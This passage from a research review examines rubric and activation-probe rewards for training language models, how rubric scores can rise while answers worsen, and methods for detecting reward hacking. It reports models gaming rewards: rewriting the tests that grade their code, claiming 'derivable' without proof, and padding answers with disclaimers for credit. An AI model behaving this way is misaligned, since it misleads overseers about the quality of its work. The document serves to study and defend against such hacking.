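Most of the 35 points do not depend on the training. By the paper's counts, inserting the untrained model's repairs already reduced false claims in its answers by 26%. The clearest effects of training are the 10-point reduction and the better repairs. A single repair attempt resolved 17% of correctly flagged claims before training and 52% afterwards.

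The policy reduced its errors while making about as many claims. Without inserted repairs, its answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model. Gemini preferred the trained policy's answers 50.9% of the time, so training does not seem to have lowered their general quality.

The reward omitted any credit for maintaining a true claim. The untrained model maintained about 37% of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. The trained policy maintained almost none, and it disputed roughly one true claim per answer.

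A claim can also count as "corrected" when the policy hasn't supplied the right detail. In one of the paper's randomly chosen examples, the policy had cited a nonexistent 2010 study on cancer metabolism. It then wrote that no such study exists and that numerous other studies support the general link. Gemini accepted this as a full correction. The new text is an improvement, but replacing an invented detail with a safe generality is much easier than finding the right one.

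A larger concern is that Gemini labeled the probes' training data and also graded the final answers, so a mistake it makes consistently could raise both the reward and the measured improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 labels by hand, which helps, but using an independent grader would have made the test stronger.

Gemma's activations seem to have been a better source of reward than its written ratings. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers used Gemma's written ratings of its repairs as the reward, and the resulting policy hallucinated more. They did not repeat that run with the final method. When they chose the best of 256 repairs by the untrained model, the probes' choice resolved the false claim about 34% of the time, compared with about 22% for the choice based on Gemma's ratings.

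### Switching to the trained policy's activations

Using the frozen model after training would mean keeping two models in memory, so Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes also worked on the trained policy's activations. They generated 32 repairs for each claim and used the probes to pick one. With the frozen model's activations, the chosen repairs corrected 22.7% of the claims and properly retracted 32.7%. With the policy's activations, the figures were 22.9% and 32.4%. The probes therefore remained useful on the policy's own activations, even after it had been trained to raise their scores on a frozen model.

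But this test leaves little room for a difference to show, because choosing among 32 repairs raised the trained policy's share of resolved claims only from 52% to 55%. For the untrained model, it raised the share from 17% to 31%. The policy may already write most of the good repairs that the probes can detect, or its remaining failures may score as highly as its successes. The second possibility would be false credit, which could affect both readers' scores. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the probes' scores with independent grades on repairs from late in training.

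The two monitoring probes, which find and classify doubtful claims, also had to work on the trained policy's activations. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims the probes catch. The table gives the paper's figures for the trained policy and estimates for the untrained model, calculated from the paper's counts per answer.

| Model | Repairs inserted into the answer? | False claims per answer | Precision | Recall |
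|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No | 17.5 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Trained | No | 15.8 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Untrained | Yes | 13.0 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Trained | Yes | 9.6 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

In validation, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen false claim scored higher than a randomly chosen true one 94% of the time. AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff, but precision and recall were measured at a cutoff of 0.7, so the recall of 0.56 or 0.61 doesn't by itself show that the probe got worse. The probe was also given claims that Gemini had already marked out in validation. In use, the other probe has to find the claims first, and any it misses count against recall.

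The table allows a fairer comparison. Precision and recall hardly changed during training without inserted repairs, but recall fell by about 6 points with them, possibly because the remaining false claims were harder to spot. These results are encouraging for monitoring, but they are weak evidence about what happens when a policy is trained against the probes, since this policy wasn't rewarded for lowering the monitoring probes' scores.

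The experiment covers one behavior and 360 steps, and the policy was still getting better at corrections when training ended. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to repair claims was easier for the policy than evading the probes, but say further optimization could plausibly change this.

### Rubric verdicts from a small frozen model

Probes can also replace the judge in rubric training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt, the answer and one criterion. A linear probe on the model's activations then estimated the probability that the answer met the criterion. They trained the probe on GPT-4o's verdicts for 500 answers and used it to train a 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions.

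GPT-4o's rubric score for the policy rose from 0.232 to 0.643. A policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts reached 0.594. GPT-4o supplied both the probe's training labels and the final scores, which raises the same concern as Gemini's double role. But when members of the research team compared answers without knowing which model had written them, they preferred the trained policy in 72 of 100 cases. So some of the improvement is probably real, although an overall preference can't show whether each criterion kept its meaning.

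Larger probe models agreed better with GPT-4o on fixed answers but trained worse policies. The policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter probe model reached only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger models scored the policy's answers more extremely, which left GRPO with fewer differences to learn from. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* also finds that a probe can be accurate and well calibrated but give nearly the same reward to everything the policy writes. If the larger models' extreme scores were mostly high, a more worrying explanation would be that much of the probe's credit was false, since GPT-4o credited the final policy with only about half of the rubric.

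### A stable direction can still give misleading scores

A concept often corresponds to a direction in a model's activation space. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning changes such directions. Two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, were trained to solve programming problems for 200 steps. In one version, the models could rewrite the tests that graded their code. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini did this in 99.9% of its answers and Llama in 78.9%.

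To find a direction for taking shortcuts, they wrote 60 pairs of sentences that differed mainly in that concept. In one pair, the first speaker closes support tickets without fixing anything in order to improve a score, while the second fixes the problem. With h⁺ and h⁻ for the activations on the two sentences, the direction is the average difference:

d = average of (h⁺ − h⁻).

They did the same for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. After training, they recalculated all three directions from the same sentences. Each new direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, or an angle of at most about 8 degrees, whether or not the models had been able to hack. Training had hardly changed how the models represented these sentences, even though their behavior had changed completely.

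The scores can change meaning even if the direction stays the same. A text's score is h · d, its activations projected onto the direction. Suppose training adds the same vector v to the activations of every text. The differences h⁺ − h⁻ stay the same, so the direction doesn't move, and the cosine similarity between the old and new directions is exactly 1. But every score changes by v · d, so a cutoff chosen before training may now be wrong.

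Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar problem in real runs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decide whether a statement follows from a set of rules, using a reward that also gave credit for answering "derivable" without a valid proof. In ten runs, the model learned to answer "derivable" in almost every case. A probe from before training still ranked the cases well, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99, but its scores no longer meant the same thing. With its original cutoff, it labelled 55% to 98% of the underivable cases as derivable.

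Under GRPO, a shift in scores that is equal for every answer to a prompt cancels out, but it would not cancel out in a monitor with a fixed cutoff. The monitoring probes in the Goodfire experiment seem to have avoided this problem, since their precision and recall at a cutoff of 0.7 changed little.

The fixed sentences also can't show whether a policy has found a new kind of text that scores well for the wrong reason. In Wu and Tang's runs, the shortcut score separated hacked answers from the others with an AUC of 0.97, but those models were not trained against that score. In a later experiment, a penalty on high shortcut scores reduced Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9%. The 0.99 similarity comes from the models trained without the penalty.

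In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) found that GRPO substantially changed the directions that represented the difference between reasoning and factual recall, although the difference remained readable. A developer who wants to reuse an old probe on a newly trained policy therefore has to test it on that policy's own answers.

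## Why scores rise while answers get worse: missing criteria, additive scoring or a fixed target

Even if a judge gives the right verdict on every criterion, the total can favor the worse answer, as it did in the warfarin example. Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of this in the medical policy they trained with their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Their panel of three frontier models compared the policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without a rubric.

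Without a rubric, the panel also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The panel had no rubric here, but Mahmoud and colleagues instructed it to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Judges with other priorities might rate the longer answers higher. Still, ratings from all three models fell for accuracy, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

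False credit explains part of the loss in overall quality. Training with the strong judge instead of GPT-4o-mini roughly halved that loss in medicine and cut it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the rest.

### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal with a different policy and training judge. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics for 300 steps and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria for whether the answer suits the particular user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to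 26.0. In an 8-billion-parameter policy, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

One HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, which a longer list of facts about fever does not help to meet. The first requires the answer to recommend care with enough urgency, without being alarmist or so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. The second requires it to ask for the missing facts that determine whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give advice for each likely situation.

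The direction of the change is more certain than its size, which depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the scores above, measured a fall of 28 points, while Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, measured a fall of only 8. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians almost as well as the average physician does (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1), but it does worse on criteria about complex responses. With no rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 94%.

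### Missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the rise in scores alongside worse answers to criteria missing from the rubrics. They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depends on the answer being correct or on something being absent. They argue that this imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should include but can't list every way it might be bloated, misleading or slightly wrong.

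During training, the policy's success on the criteria that reward content rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest rise in safety disclaimers (from 25.6% to 60.4%). Success on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given prompt, the number of content criteria a checkpoint met correlated with the length of its answer (0.53) and the number of incorrect claims in it (0.20), but barely with the share of claims that were incorrect (−0.01). This suggests that the policy made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

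*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves a general version of this argument. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the agent's proxy depends on only J of them, with J < L. The attributes compete for limited resources. If the proxy increases with every attribute it includes, fully optimizing it drives the omitted attributes to their lowest possible values. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could raise the proxy further by lowering that attribute and using the freed resources to increase an included one. The paper also gives conditions under which the person's overall utility falls without limit.

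This theorem applies well to conciseness, because every added paragraph directly reduces it, but less well to accuracy, since a longer answer can still be entirely correct. It also fits practice imperfectly, because real rubrics give these qualities a little weight and real training stops long before the optimum. Still, the theorem holds for any proxy that increases with the measured attributes, whether the proxy adds or multiplies them, so it predicts that changing the aggregation rule should not help much if omission is the whole problem.

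Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and they could not test that prediction because all their runs used a weighted sum. HealthBench's more balanced criteria also can't explain one of their supporting observations, that the trained policy lost less overall quality on HealthBench prompts (from 4.64 to 4.41). They call the smaller loss consistent with that balance, but the policy had trained on the original, unbalanced rubrics, and the panel rated its quality without using any rubric.

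### Additive scoring

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* accepts that the reversal is real but attributes it to compensation. Under a weighted sum, a policy that misses the critical decision can make up the lost points with easier material, as the paper's edit test showed. The paper therefore keeps the content of the criteria and changes how the reward combines them. Its method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation. A group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

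Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise. (Complying with a penalty criterion means avoiding what it describes.) The verdict on group k, its weight and the total reward are

sₖ = product of qᵢ over the group, Wₖ = sum of |wᵢ| over the group, R = (W₁s₁ + … + W_K·s_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K).

Suppose that the policy complies with each criterion independently, with probability pᵢ. The value of getting better at criterion i is then

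∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = Wₖ / (W₁ + … + W_K) · (product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group).

Under the weighted sum, the same improvement is worth wᵢ divided by the total weight, however good or bad the rest of the answer is. In a group of four equally weighted criteria, the new rule makes an improvement worth more than the sum does only if the policy meets each of the other three more than 63% of the time. If the policy meets each of them 90% of the time, the improvement is worth almost three times as much as under the sum, and at 30% it is worth about a tenth as much.

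ProRubric also ends each group's description with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. One training prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria become four groups:

| Group | Weight | The group fails if the answer, for example, |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency recognition | 59 | presents the situation as non-urgent |
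| Possible causes | 118 | mentions only harmless causes |
| Expected tests | 36 | leaves out CT scans of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon |

The reward in this example also has two weaknesses. It still adds the groups together, so an answer that fails emergency recognition but passes everything else gets 174 of 233 points, or 75%. The emergency group requires advice not to eat or drink before the examination, so an answer that sends the user straight to hospital but leaves out that advice gets no credit for the referral.

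### A fixed target

Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to a rubric that never changes. Many criteria in large rubric collections are general templates, such as "well-organized", that appear with prompt after prompt. Suppose a policy discovers that opening with a tidy bulleted summary satisfies that criterion, whatever the summary contains. Training then reinforces this opening at every step, on every prompt that uses the template. In this view, a shortcut that is always rewarded will come to dominate the policy's answers even if the rubric is reasonably complete and its aggregation rule is sensible.

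The placeholder lists in their late-stage answers fit this account. If it is right, making the credit for any one criterion unreliable could help without adding new criteria, because only answers that are good in many ways would score well consistently.

### Changing one thing at a time

A set of medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the best evidence for separating omission from compensation. Each result in the table is the average of three runs of the 4-billion-parameter policy. "Sum" means the ordinary weighted sum.

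| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Sum, with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
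| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a KL penalty (τ = 0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Sum, plus an appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric, plus an appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness by 8.9 points and slightly improved coverage. Missing criteria alone would not explain this, because the grouped rubric omits the same qualities. The result is good evidence that the weighted sum is part of why answers get worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and graded the final answers, which could have favored the method, but groups written by another model gave a similar score (38.1, against 39.8 for the matching run).

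However, partial credit for each group worked about as well as strict conjunction, and so did one overall score for the whole checklist, so strictness doesn't seem to be what helps. The researchers conclude only that none of these rewards scores each criterion alone and adds up the results. The formula for the value of an improvement therefore can't be the full explanation.

In these runs, the training judge read each group of requirements and returned one verdict for it; no program multiplied separate verdicts together. Grouping therefore changed how the judge read the answer as well as how the reward combined its findings, which confounds the comparison. A judge that considers several requirements together might give less false credit. Multiplying verdicts made one at a time would show how much of the improvement comes from aggregation itself.

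ProRubric's result is encouraging for readability. In medicine, it matches the single overall score, which Gunjal and colleagues had also found strongest, and still gives a reader two to five verdicts per answer.

Length is a poor explanation for the worse answers. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness. Answers from the model trained on grouped criteria were much longer (10,400 characters on average against 6,800) and still scored higher. However, the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test can't rule out that much shorter answers would be better.

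Changing the weights did not help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalized needless tests, but appropriateness stayed near 25. This may have failed because a larger weight on a decision does little to help a policy that rarely gets the decision right.

The KL penalty restored appropriateness mainly by keeping the policy from changing. With τ at 0.005 or 0.01, the weighted sum gave lower coverage and almost the same poor appropriateness. At 0.04, appropriateness reached 49.3, but the policy kept only a third of its gain in coverage. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, explain that the penalty is indiscriminate because it also discourages moves towards answers that the reward model can judge well. The penalty worked better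 when combined with ProRubric. At τ = 0.01, that policy scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, so it kept nearly half of ProRubric's coverage gain and lost only 6 points of appropriateness.

### One added criterion

The same experiments also support the omission argument. The researchers added one fixed criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Under the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping did. Adding it to ProRubric raised the score to 43.1. Grouping and the fixed criterion together recovered 17 points, close to the 19-point sum of their separate gains, so in medicine omission and additive scoring seem to be largely separate problems.

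This comparison favors the new criterion in two ways. The criterion rewards almost exactly what the appropriateness test measures, which is why it is not counted as part of ProRubric. It also has the same weight as an average group, so it accounts for a sixth to a third of the total reward. But the training judge applied it badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the judge's "unmet" verdicts on the untrained model's answers and found 52% of them unwarranted.

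The judge seems to have used the criterion mainly as a penalty for extra material. It marked the criterion unmet in 54% of the untrained model's answers. Adding rubric terms to those answers raised the figure to 82%, while deleting their most important sentence raised it only to 57%. So even an unreliable penalty for extra material can help when the rest of the rubric has almost no such penalties.

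Every policy in the table trained by reinforcement learning scores below the untrained model's 54.1 for appropriateness. The researchers see this as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the detailed criteria. But one of their control runs shows that a model can answer more appropriately while meeting more of the criteria. They trained the model to imitate published answers, each chosen as the best of six by its rubric score. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench score matched ProRubric's. This isn't a clean comparison, because the model copied finished answers instead of searching for its own. Imitation also lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's score on a graduate-level science test by 12 points.

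When the researchers repeated the medical runs and tested them every 50 steps, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. With ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at step 50 and ended at 35.3. Yang and colleagues' gold score, which resembles coverage more than appropriateness, rose until about step 240. Their argument that training reinforces shortcuts over many steps fits that late decline better than the early drop in appropriateness.

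### Science and dialogue

The results differed for science, where grouping the criteria word for word, using one overall score, or rewriting the criteria one at a time each recovered no more than 3.2 of the 11.2 points of appropriateness that policies lost. ProRubric recovered 7.5. The researchers think that science criteria already require difficult work from the judge, such as checking a derivation, and that combining them word for word overloads it.

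The losses suggest that the rubric was missing criteria. On a set of research questions, the share of answers that avoided repetition and unhelpful material fell by about 35 percentage points after training with the weighted sum, and the share that adapted to the user's context fell by 14 to 18 points. The policy added material, much of it correct, that the rubric did little to discourage. It wasn't doing this to make up for failing to answer the main request, which it answered slightly more often than before. ProRubric's rewritten descriptions and failure clauses may have helped by adding requirements that the original criteria lacked.

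That restraint is a disadvantage when the goal is breadth. On ResearchQA, where the rubric measures how fully an answer covers a topic, the 4-billion-parameter ProRubric policy scored 61.1, compared with 62.9 for the weighted sum.

In dialogue, word-for-word groups were enough to bring appropriateness back to the untrained model's level (45.9 against 45.6) in the one run reported. The evidence for compensation is therefore strong in medicine and dialogue but weak in science.

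### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tested their own explanation with rubric dropout. At each training step, they removed a random fraction f of the criteria for each prompt, always keeping at least three, and computed the usual weighted share from those that remained. They scored all responses to the same prompt on the same criteria, so the scores remained comparable. Evaluation always used the full rubric.

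Dropping about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average gold score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The largest gains across model sizes were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The overclaim fraction also fell, from 37.3% to 29.5% in the larger science policy. Peak scores hardly changed, so dropping criteria mostly slowed the later decline. The science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with all the criteria.

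The 3-point gain in medicine is uncertain because only one of two runs showed it. A 4-billion-parameter policy scored 26.2% with dropout and 23.2% without, but Yang and colleagues ran the dropout setting twice, and the other run scored 23.1%. Almost every other result comes from a single run. The science gains are more convincing because they appear at all three model sizes.

It is also unclear whether dropout works by removing a fixed target. If all criteria have equal weight and dropout always keeps the same number of them, the average reward for any answer over the random choices equals its full-rubric reward. The ideal policy therefore stays the same, and dropout can change only how training approaches it.

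Yang and colleagues suggest that added noise alters this route. Let δₖ be a response's verdict on criterion k minus the average verdict in its group. If dropout removes each criterion independently, the variance it adds to the response's advantage, before GRPO rescales it, is

f(1 − f) · (w₁²δ₁² + … + w_K²δ_K²).

Suppose two responses are each 1 point ahead of their group. One gets its whole lead from a single criterion, and the other gets 0.1 from each of ten. With f = 0.5, both keep an average lead of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and about 0.16 for the second. Training therefore gets a much noisier signal from the response that relies on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

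Most of their runs made only about 1.3 passes through the training data, so the policy saw a typical prompt once or twice and had little chance to exploit its rubric. If a fixed target is the problem, the policy must mainly be exploiting criteria that many prompts share, as the "well-organized" example assumes.

Ordinary dropout seldom removes a requirement that several criteria repeat. If three criteria repeat it and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. This raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of domain and model size. The 2.8 again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, and averaging both runs of each method reduces that gain to about 0.9.

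POW3R, a method that focuses on the most informative criteria by giving more weight to those on which the responses in a group differ, had the opposite effect. In the medical test, it scored 27.0%, below the 28.2% for no intervention, and had the highest overclaim fraction of the 8-billion-parameter medical runs. Yang and colleagues used a simplified version without the usual smoothing, so this may not apply to the original method. The result does fit the earlier worked example, where the criterion with the most variance was also the one the judge most often got wrong.

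### Other ways to limit compensation

Before rubric rewards became common, researchers had already tried to limit how far a high score on one quality could make up for a low score on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) replaces each reward r with log σ(r − r_ref), the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the answer beats a reference answer with score r_ref. Adding these logarithms for several qualities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the total is high only if the answer does well on all of them. The policy also gains little by raising a score that is already good. A small increase in r raises the transformed reward by about 0.88 times as much when the answer is 2 points behind the reference, but by only 0.12 times as much when it is 2 points ahead.

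Constrained RLHF, which Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets a limit for each reward model. As Dai and colleagues describe it, the method keeps the policy from raising any score past the point where it stops being useful. This suits labelled heads and other open-ended scores better than yes-or-no criteria, where a policy that has met one criterion can raise its total only by meeting others.

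*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with criteria that depend on one another. For example, an answer that recommends the wrong medicine should not get credit for explaining how to take it. Such credit is false even though the judge's verdict on each criterion may be correct on its own. The method, GEAR, draws a graph for each rubric, with links showing which criteria are prerequisites for others and which apply only under certain conditions. It treats each verdict as uncertain evidence and adjusts the probability that a criterion deserves credit according to the criteria it depends on. Lv and colleagues report better task performance and less leaked credit in several domains. Unlike ProRubric, GEAR requires these links to be identified correctly, but it can withhold credit from a dependent criterion without cancelling the rest of its group.

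### Finding omissions before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for missing criteria before a policy can exploit them. One model attacks a draft rubric by writing an answer that meets every criterion but does the task badly. A separate judge confirms the defect, and another model revises the rubric so that the answer loses credit. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the draft rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only the city's name. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks until the revision adds a check for the error.

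On fixed pairs of answers, the revised rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the next best method. Longer rubrics do not explain the improvement, since the average rubric on one benchmark grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing a real answer.

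Policies trained on these rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models, including every comparison that adjusted for length or style. This is indirect evidence of less hacking, because the researchers did not track a reference judgment during training. RubricArmor can add missing criteria, but its attack looks only for bad answers that earn full marks. It can't find an answer that fails the critical criterion and still earns most of the points from other criteria, so it does not fix this problem with additive scoring.

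### Revising the rubric during training

*MetaRubric* starts from evidence that judges give false credit, but it changes several things at once. The researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When the researchers deleted only general statements, the two models still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore reduced credit more than deleting general statements did, but far less than it should have.

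Their reward scores each criterion on whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the available evidence supports it, then keeps the lowest of the three scores. The total also depends on relevance, coherence and conciseness, which ordinary rubrics often omit. Between stages of training, the method gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails and rewrites unclear criteria. It accepts a rewrite only if it keeps the original requirement and makes verdicts on held-out responses agree better with a reference panel.

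With Qwen3-4B, the full method, which revises the rubric during training, raised accuracy on HealthBench-Hard from 8.8 to 13.0, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric. A new policy trained from scratch on the final rubric, without further revisions, reached only 9.0, lower than the policy trained on the original rubric. The ranking was the same on a dental X-ray benchmark, where the full method scored 26.4, ordinary GRPO 23.2, and the final rubric alone 21.8.

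These results are the most direct support for the idea that changing the rubric during training helps in itself, since a better-written final list did not reproduce the gains. The advantage may come less from preventing shortcuts than from timing, because revisions that address a policy's late mistakes may be poor guidance early in training. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

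## Whether decomposition helps to detect reward hacking

Revising a reward during training, as *MetaRubric* does, requires knowing what has gone wrong with it. Finding that out involves three tasks:

- Noticing: recognizing that the reward has stopped tracking quality, ideally in time to stop the run.
- Locating: identifying the component, or the habit of the policy, that earns the undeserved reward.
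- Discovery: finding a hack that nobody thought to look for.

A readable reward should make reward hacking easier to detect, because it offers many scores to watch instead of one. But several detectors work without readable parts, and researchers have mostly tested the detectors that use such parts on hacks they already knew about.

### What component curves can and cannot show

A team with a readable reward can plot each component's average score during training. The most useful pattern is one score rising while another stays flat, which can be a sign of compensation. In the strong-judge medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, scores rose on the criteria that reward content but did not rise on the others.

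The same pattern can also be harmless. In the tool-calling runs by Hamidieh and colleagues, reasoning got shorter with little loss of accuracy. The plot can suggest where to look for reward hacking, but someone still has to read the answers to confirm it.

A component's curve adds honest and false credit together, so the curve alone doesn't reveal false credit. In the worked example with two criteria, nine-tenths of the credit for criterion B was false, yet the plot would show B as the run's greatest success. To separate the two kinds of credit, a better judge has to regrade some of the answers.

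The breakdown makes that check less work. A team could start with the criteria that rose most and regrade 100 of the answers that earned credit for each. For B, it would find about 90 undeserved credits, with a standard error of about 3 points. The exploitation rate applies the same idea to a whole rubric. In both cases, the outside judgment reveals the problem, and the breakdown helps to direct that judgment. The breakdown can't help to direct it for omission.

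### Reconstructing a reward from behavior

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, built a detector for models whose reward is opaque or unavailable. It needs only responses from the model before and after training, plus some examples of hacking. The method reverses the formula for the ideal policy. If training multiplies each response's probability by exp(R/τ)/Z, then

R(x, y) = τ · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + τ · log Z.

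A response that training made much more probable must therefore have had a high reward. Z is impractical to calculate, but the method avoids the need for it:

1. For each prompt, Beigi and colleagues collect one response from the trained model and four from the starting model. They train a network of about 98 million parameters to pick out the trained model's response by giving it the highest score. The network assigns response i the probability e^(Rᵢ) / (e^(R₁) + … + e^(R₅)). If the trained model's response scores 2 and the others score 0, that probability is 65%. Z is the same for all five responses, so it cancels out.
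2. They use a sparse autoencoder to split the activations just before the network's final score into features. The score is linear in those activations, so it becomes a sum of contributions ωᵢ·fᵢ, where fᵢ is the feature's activation and ωᵢ its weight.
3. They take a labelled set of about 100 to 500 hacked responses and calculate each feature's average contribution to their reward.
4. They compare that average with the feature's ordinary contribution, which has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ:

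Hᵢ = (average contribution on hacked responses − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

The method flags a feature if its average contribution on hacked responses is positive and its Hᵢ is greater than 2. Suppose a padding feature normally contributes 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contributes 0.6 on hacked responses. That is 2.5 standard deviations above normal, so its Hᵢ is 2.5 and the method flags it. A helpfulness feature that rises from 1.0 to 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4 has an Hᵢ of only 0.5, so the method doesn't flag it. It contributes twice as much as the padding feature to the reward for hacked responses, but it contributes almost that much to ordinary responses too.

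The threshold is stricter than it looks because the formula divides by the standard deviation of individual responses, which is ten times that of an average over 100 responses. A flagged feature is therefore at least 20 standard errors above normal, so flags are very unlikely to arise by chance. However, a hack that raises fifty features slightly might produce no flags.

To detect hacking in a new response, Beigi and colleagues measure how much of its reward comes from the flagged features. The table compares this measure with the proxy score and a simple heuristic for each kind of hacking. The first three columns of figures give the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

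| Kind of hacking | Proxy score | Heuristic | Flagged features | Average precision of flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimized synthetic reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The abstract of *IR³* reports precision of over 90%, but these results are for other measures. A detector with an AUC of about 0.9 can still raise many false alarms. For example, if a tenth of all responses are hacks, a cutoff that catches 80% of them might also flag 15% of the rest, and only 37% of the flagged responses would be hacks. The last column gives precision averaged over all cutoffs, which stays below 0.85.

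The flagged features detect hacks clearly better than the two alternatives in the table, but neither alternative was trained on the labelled hacks. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison, and it might detect hacks just as well without readable features. For excessive length, a simple heuristic does nearly as well as the flagged features.

The features have the advantage of also helping to locate the hack. The method flagged 22 features for excessive length, and GPT-4o's descriptions of them fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. The 19 features for excessive caution fell into refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases. However, GPT-4o based its descriptions only on passages from hacked responses. A feature that is also active on good text would still get a name that sounds like a hack, and removing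 it could do harm.

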